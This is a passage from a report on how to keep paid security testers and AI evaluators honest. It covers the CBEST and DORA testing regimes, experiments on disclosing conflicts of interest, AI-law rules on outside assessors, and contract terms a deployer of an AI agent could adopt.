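The British scheme, CBEST, began in 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* calls it "regulator-led", although the company runs the project from day to day. One outside firm studies who might attack the company and how, and another carries out the attacks. A test takes about nine to 12 months, including roughly 14 weeks for the attack phase.

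Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator names the services to test, so the company can't leave out an inconvenient part of its business. The company then proposes the computer systems behind each service and explains its choice, and the two sides agree on what the testers should try to do, such as altering payment records. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the company excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff, altered a report or pushed for a positive result.

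The regulator's standard contract clauses let it demand every draft of the tester's report as well as the final version, which makes it harder for a company to privately persuade its tester to drop a finding. A company that thinks the draft is inaccurate can raise this with the regulator at or before a review meeting that the testers also attend.

The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU, a similar framework for EU countries, dates from 2018. Under the *TIBER-EU framework*, a public authority monitors and guides each test, and nobody passes or fails. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for many large financial companies. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* sets out the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU closely. The companies covered include the biggest banks and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of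 the past two years.

| | CBEST (UK) | DORA tests, modelled on TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester | The company, from firms the Bank of England has accredited | The company, but the authority can block a tester that doesn't meet the rules |
| Who decides the scope | The regulator names the services; the company and regulator agree on the rest | The company drafts it and its board approves it; the authority must then approve it |
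| Who sees the results | The company and the regulator, which can demand all drafts | The company and the authority, which gets the testers' report, a summary and a repair plan |
| Internal testers | No; the attacks must come from an accredited outside firm | Sometimes, with the authority's approval |

Under DORA, an outside testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and insurance against negligence. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, which prevents a company from buying a token test. The testers report every week to the company and the authority's staff, who must both approve any change to the plan, including its scope.

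Under the text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, a company that wants to use its own staff as testers must first show that it has enough resources, and the authority must ensure that it avoids conflicts of interest. The firm that researches likely attackers must still come from outside. The internal testers must have worked for the company or its group for at least a year. Every third test needs outside testers, and a mixed team counts as internal, so a company tested once every three years could go nine years between fully external tests. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always hire outside testers. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) reports that the central bank adopted the TIBER-EU framework for their tests in November 2025.

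These rules can already apply to a deployer. If a large bank relies on an AI agent for a critical service such as payments, its next test could cover the agent. But the bank's customers and business partners don't normally see the report, so the scheme mainly helps the regulator.

### Whether oversight has made the tests less biased

Client-paid testers do report problems under these schemes. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* counted 469 successful attack techniques across 13 CBEST tests, or about 36 per test. This doesn't show that oversight made the testers more candid, because CBEST tests also last longer than ordinary ones and target live systems, and the regulator chooses most of the companies tested. An unsupervised team with the same time and access might have found just as much.

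The published evidence is therefore stronger for the design of these schemes than for their effect. Using records they already have or can demand, the regulators could count how often a finding became less severe between the first draft and the final report, and how often testers complained of pressure. They could also compare each CBEST report with the last ordinary penetration test that the same bank bought. If the CBEST test found serious flaws in systems that the ordinary test had passed, the regulators could check whether the earlier testers had missed those flaws or played them down. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*, which summarises the tests' findings, concentrates instead on banks' weaknesses and how to fix them.

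### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest is much cheaper than supervision by a regulator. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. A reader who knows about the conflict is supposed to trust the advice less and so reach a better judgment. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* and found that disclosure could make the advice worse.

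Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 147 students were paid to play a game with six jars of coins. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. "Advisers" examined it closely, knew that its value was between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of those sessions the estimator saw a note disclosing this incentive under the adviser's figure.

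| Average across the six jars (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The estimators trusted them less, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, too little to cancel the extra exaggeration. The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Individual guesses were further from the truth, and estimators earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

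Cain and colleagues offer two explanations, which they explored further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A red team might similarly feel free to be lenient about a borderline flaw because it disclosed who paid on the first page of its report.

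One weakness of the experiment, which Cain acknowledges, is that people tended to guess too low, so an inflated suggestion sometimes brought them closer to the truth. A second experiment with 261 people therefore used the sale prices of four houses, which people could judge better, and kept each adviser and estimator together for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly.

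Later experiments found more benefit from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure helped where advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first, as doctors do.

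Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers often knew a narrow range that contained the true answer, so any figure outside it was a lie, and in Church and Kuang's experiment a listener who chose to punish a liar always succeeded. In medicine, a biased adviser usually has a plausible excuse and may not know about the bias. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction between obvious lies and hidden bias is useful. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse.

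AI red teaming includes both kinds of judgment. A tester who reports that an attack never worked, when the logs record six successes, has no excuse. In such cases, disclosure combined with access to the logs might work as it did in the later experiments. Rating a flaw "medium" or "high" is more like estimating the value of a coin jar, and disclosure may do little good there or even some harm.

What the tester discloses also matters. Every bank already assumes that the software company paid for the test, so confirming it adds almost nothing, but the tester's shares in the client or pending job offer would be new information. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer so that readers can decide whether they need another test. This is more practical than asking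 readers to guess how far to adjust a severity rating.

### What AI law asks of outside assessors

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has some of the most detailed rules for outside evaluation. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

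Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator but has to justify the choice to the EU's AI Office and give the office any available evaluation reports, subject to confidentiality. The code doesn't create a fund to pay evaluators or a body to assign them. The free access it promises is for outsiders who study a model after release, and it doesn't come with payment for their work.

The AI Act provides for outside approval of some high-risk systems, mainly certain biometric ones. The company that built the system can usually choose any approved assessor. The assessor must be independent of the company and its competitors. Most other high-risk systems need only the builder's own assessment.

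California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how much outside evaluators were involved before a release. It doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Under both, a company could use a lenient evaluator and describe the arrangement accurately.

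Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act in Congress, the verification schemes described earlier, go further by having government approve the assessors. Approval sets a minimum standard of quality, but the developer typically still chooses and pays the assessor. The federal bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

All of these rules apply to companies that build models or systems. Fewer rules cover ordinary deployers, but New York City's law on hiring tools applies to employers that use them. Before using such a tool, an employer needs a bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial stake in either. The employer can still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

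Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found audit reports on only 18. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. The audits test for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, but they don't test whether an attacker could manipulate the tool.

California's privacy rules come closer to security testing. They require businesses that handle large amounts of personal data to have yearly cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in 2028. The auditor can be an employee, but must then report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity. The auditor also can't rely mainly on what managers say. The business certifies to the state that it completed the audit, and customers have no right to see the report. These rules could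 cover a retailer whose AI refund agent reads customers' records, but they don't specifically require anyone to test the agent by attacking it.

### Terms a deployer could adopt now

A deployer and its customers can write stronger terms into their own contracts. The retailer with the refund agent could start by having someone outside the product team hire the tester. An audit committee is the obvious choice, and a smaller company could use its finance or legal chief, provided that person's bonus doesn't depend on the launch. The contract would give only that committee or executive the power to change the scope, end the work or approve payment.

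This term is modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley, although its separate effect is unclear. The experiment in which professional auditors imagined working for different clients provides better evidence that hiring matters in general. But the finance chief still works for the retailer and wants the sale too. The retailer could go further by proposing three qualified firms and letting the bank choose one.

A second term would require the tester to list every exclusion, not just the attacks the client refused, and say who decided on each. The list should also include the changes that would make the result out of date, which for the refund agent might be a new underlying model or a higher refund limit. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

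The card industry's suggested report and DORA's scope document both include something like this list. No study shows that it makes clients choose a wider scope, but an experiment Cain describes, which he ran with Moore, gives a reason to be specific. They asked 112 students questions such as the size of the US population, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. The false figures influenced the answers even when the students were warned which way someone was trying to push them. A general statement that "limitations apply" may have just as little effect on a reader who has just seen "no critical findings". If the report says specifically that email was excluded, the bank at least knows what to ask about.

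The fee should be the same whatever the tester finds. The contract should also rule out less obvious rewards, such as a bonus if the bank signs or a free retest only if the first report is mild. The accountants' rules and the Gujarat reforms both included this condition, but neither shows its effect on its own.

A flat fee also leaves the tester hoping for next year's work. The retailer could reduce that pressure by signing for two years, with no right to cancel because of the findings, and agreeing not to rehire the same firm immediately afterwards. A harsh report in the first year then couldn't cost the tester the second year's fee, and in the second year the tester would have no renewal to protect. The Chinese evidence on departing audit partners gives this idea some support. But the retailer could be stuck with a bad tester, so it should be able to cancel for poor work if someone outside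 the company agrees.

To stop the retailer from shopping for a clean report, its contract with the bank should require it to list every outside security test of the agent that it commissioned in the past year, including tests it stopped early. The list should give each test's date, tester, version and scope. Medicine has unusually good evidence of what happens without such a list. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator with what appeared in medical journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 others, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the regulator considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

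The researchers could discover this only because drug companies had to register the trials before anyone knew the results. A retailer could likewise tell the bank about each test when it signs the contract with the tester. The bank can't easily check that the list is complete, but a false list would be a breach of contract, and each tester would know if its own report was missing. The retailer might also commission fewer tests in response. To avoid this, the bank could accept that some tests were for internal use and ask for their findings only if they covered the same version and functions as the published test.

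Finally, the tester should send the full report directly to the bank, under a confidentiality agreement, when the retailer receives its final copy. The limits on redaction suggested earlier would still apply, and the report should also show any changes the retailer requested. This follows CBEST, where the regulator can ask for the drafts. It also fits ISED's advice to give trusted readers more detail than the public. If a serious flaw has not been fixed, the tester could tell the bank that it exists but withhold the details for up to 60 days while the retailer repairs it.

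The evidence that full delivery would make testers more honest is indirect. S&P's ratings improved once investors could compare them with those of Egan-Jones, and a full report makes that kind of comparison possible. But many customers don't read the SOC 2 reports they already receive. The bank could also ask to meet the testers for an hour without the retailer present, much as CBEST testers meet the regulator at the end of a test. It could ask them which finding worried them most and what they would have tried with another week.
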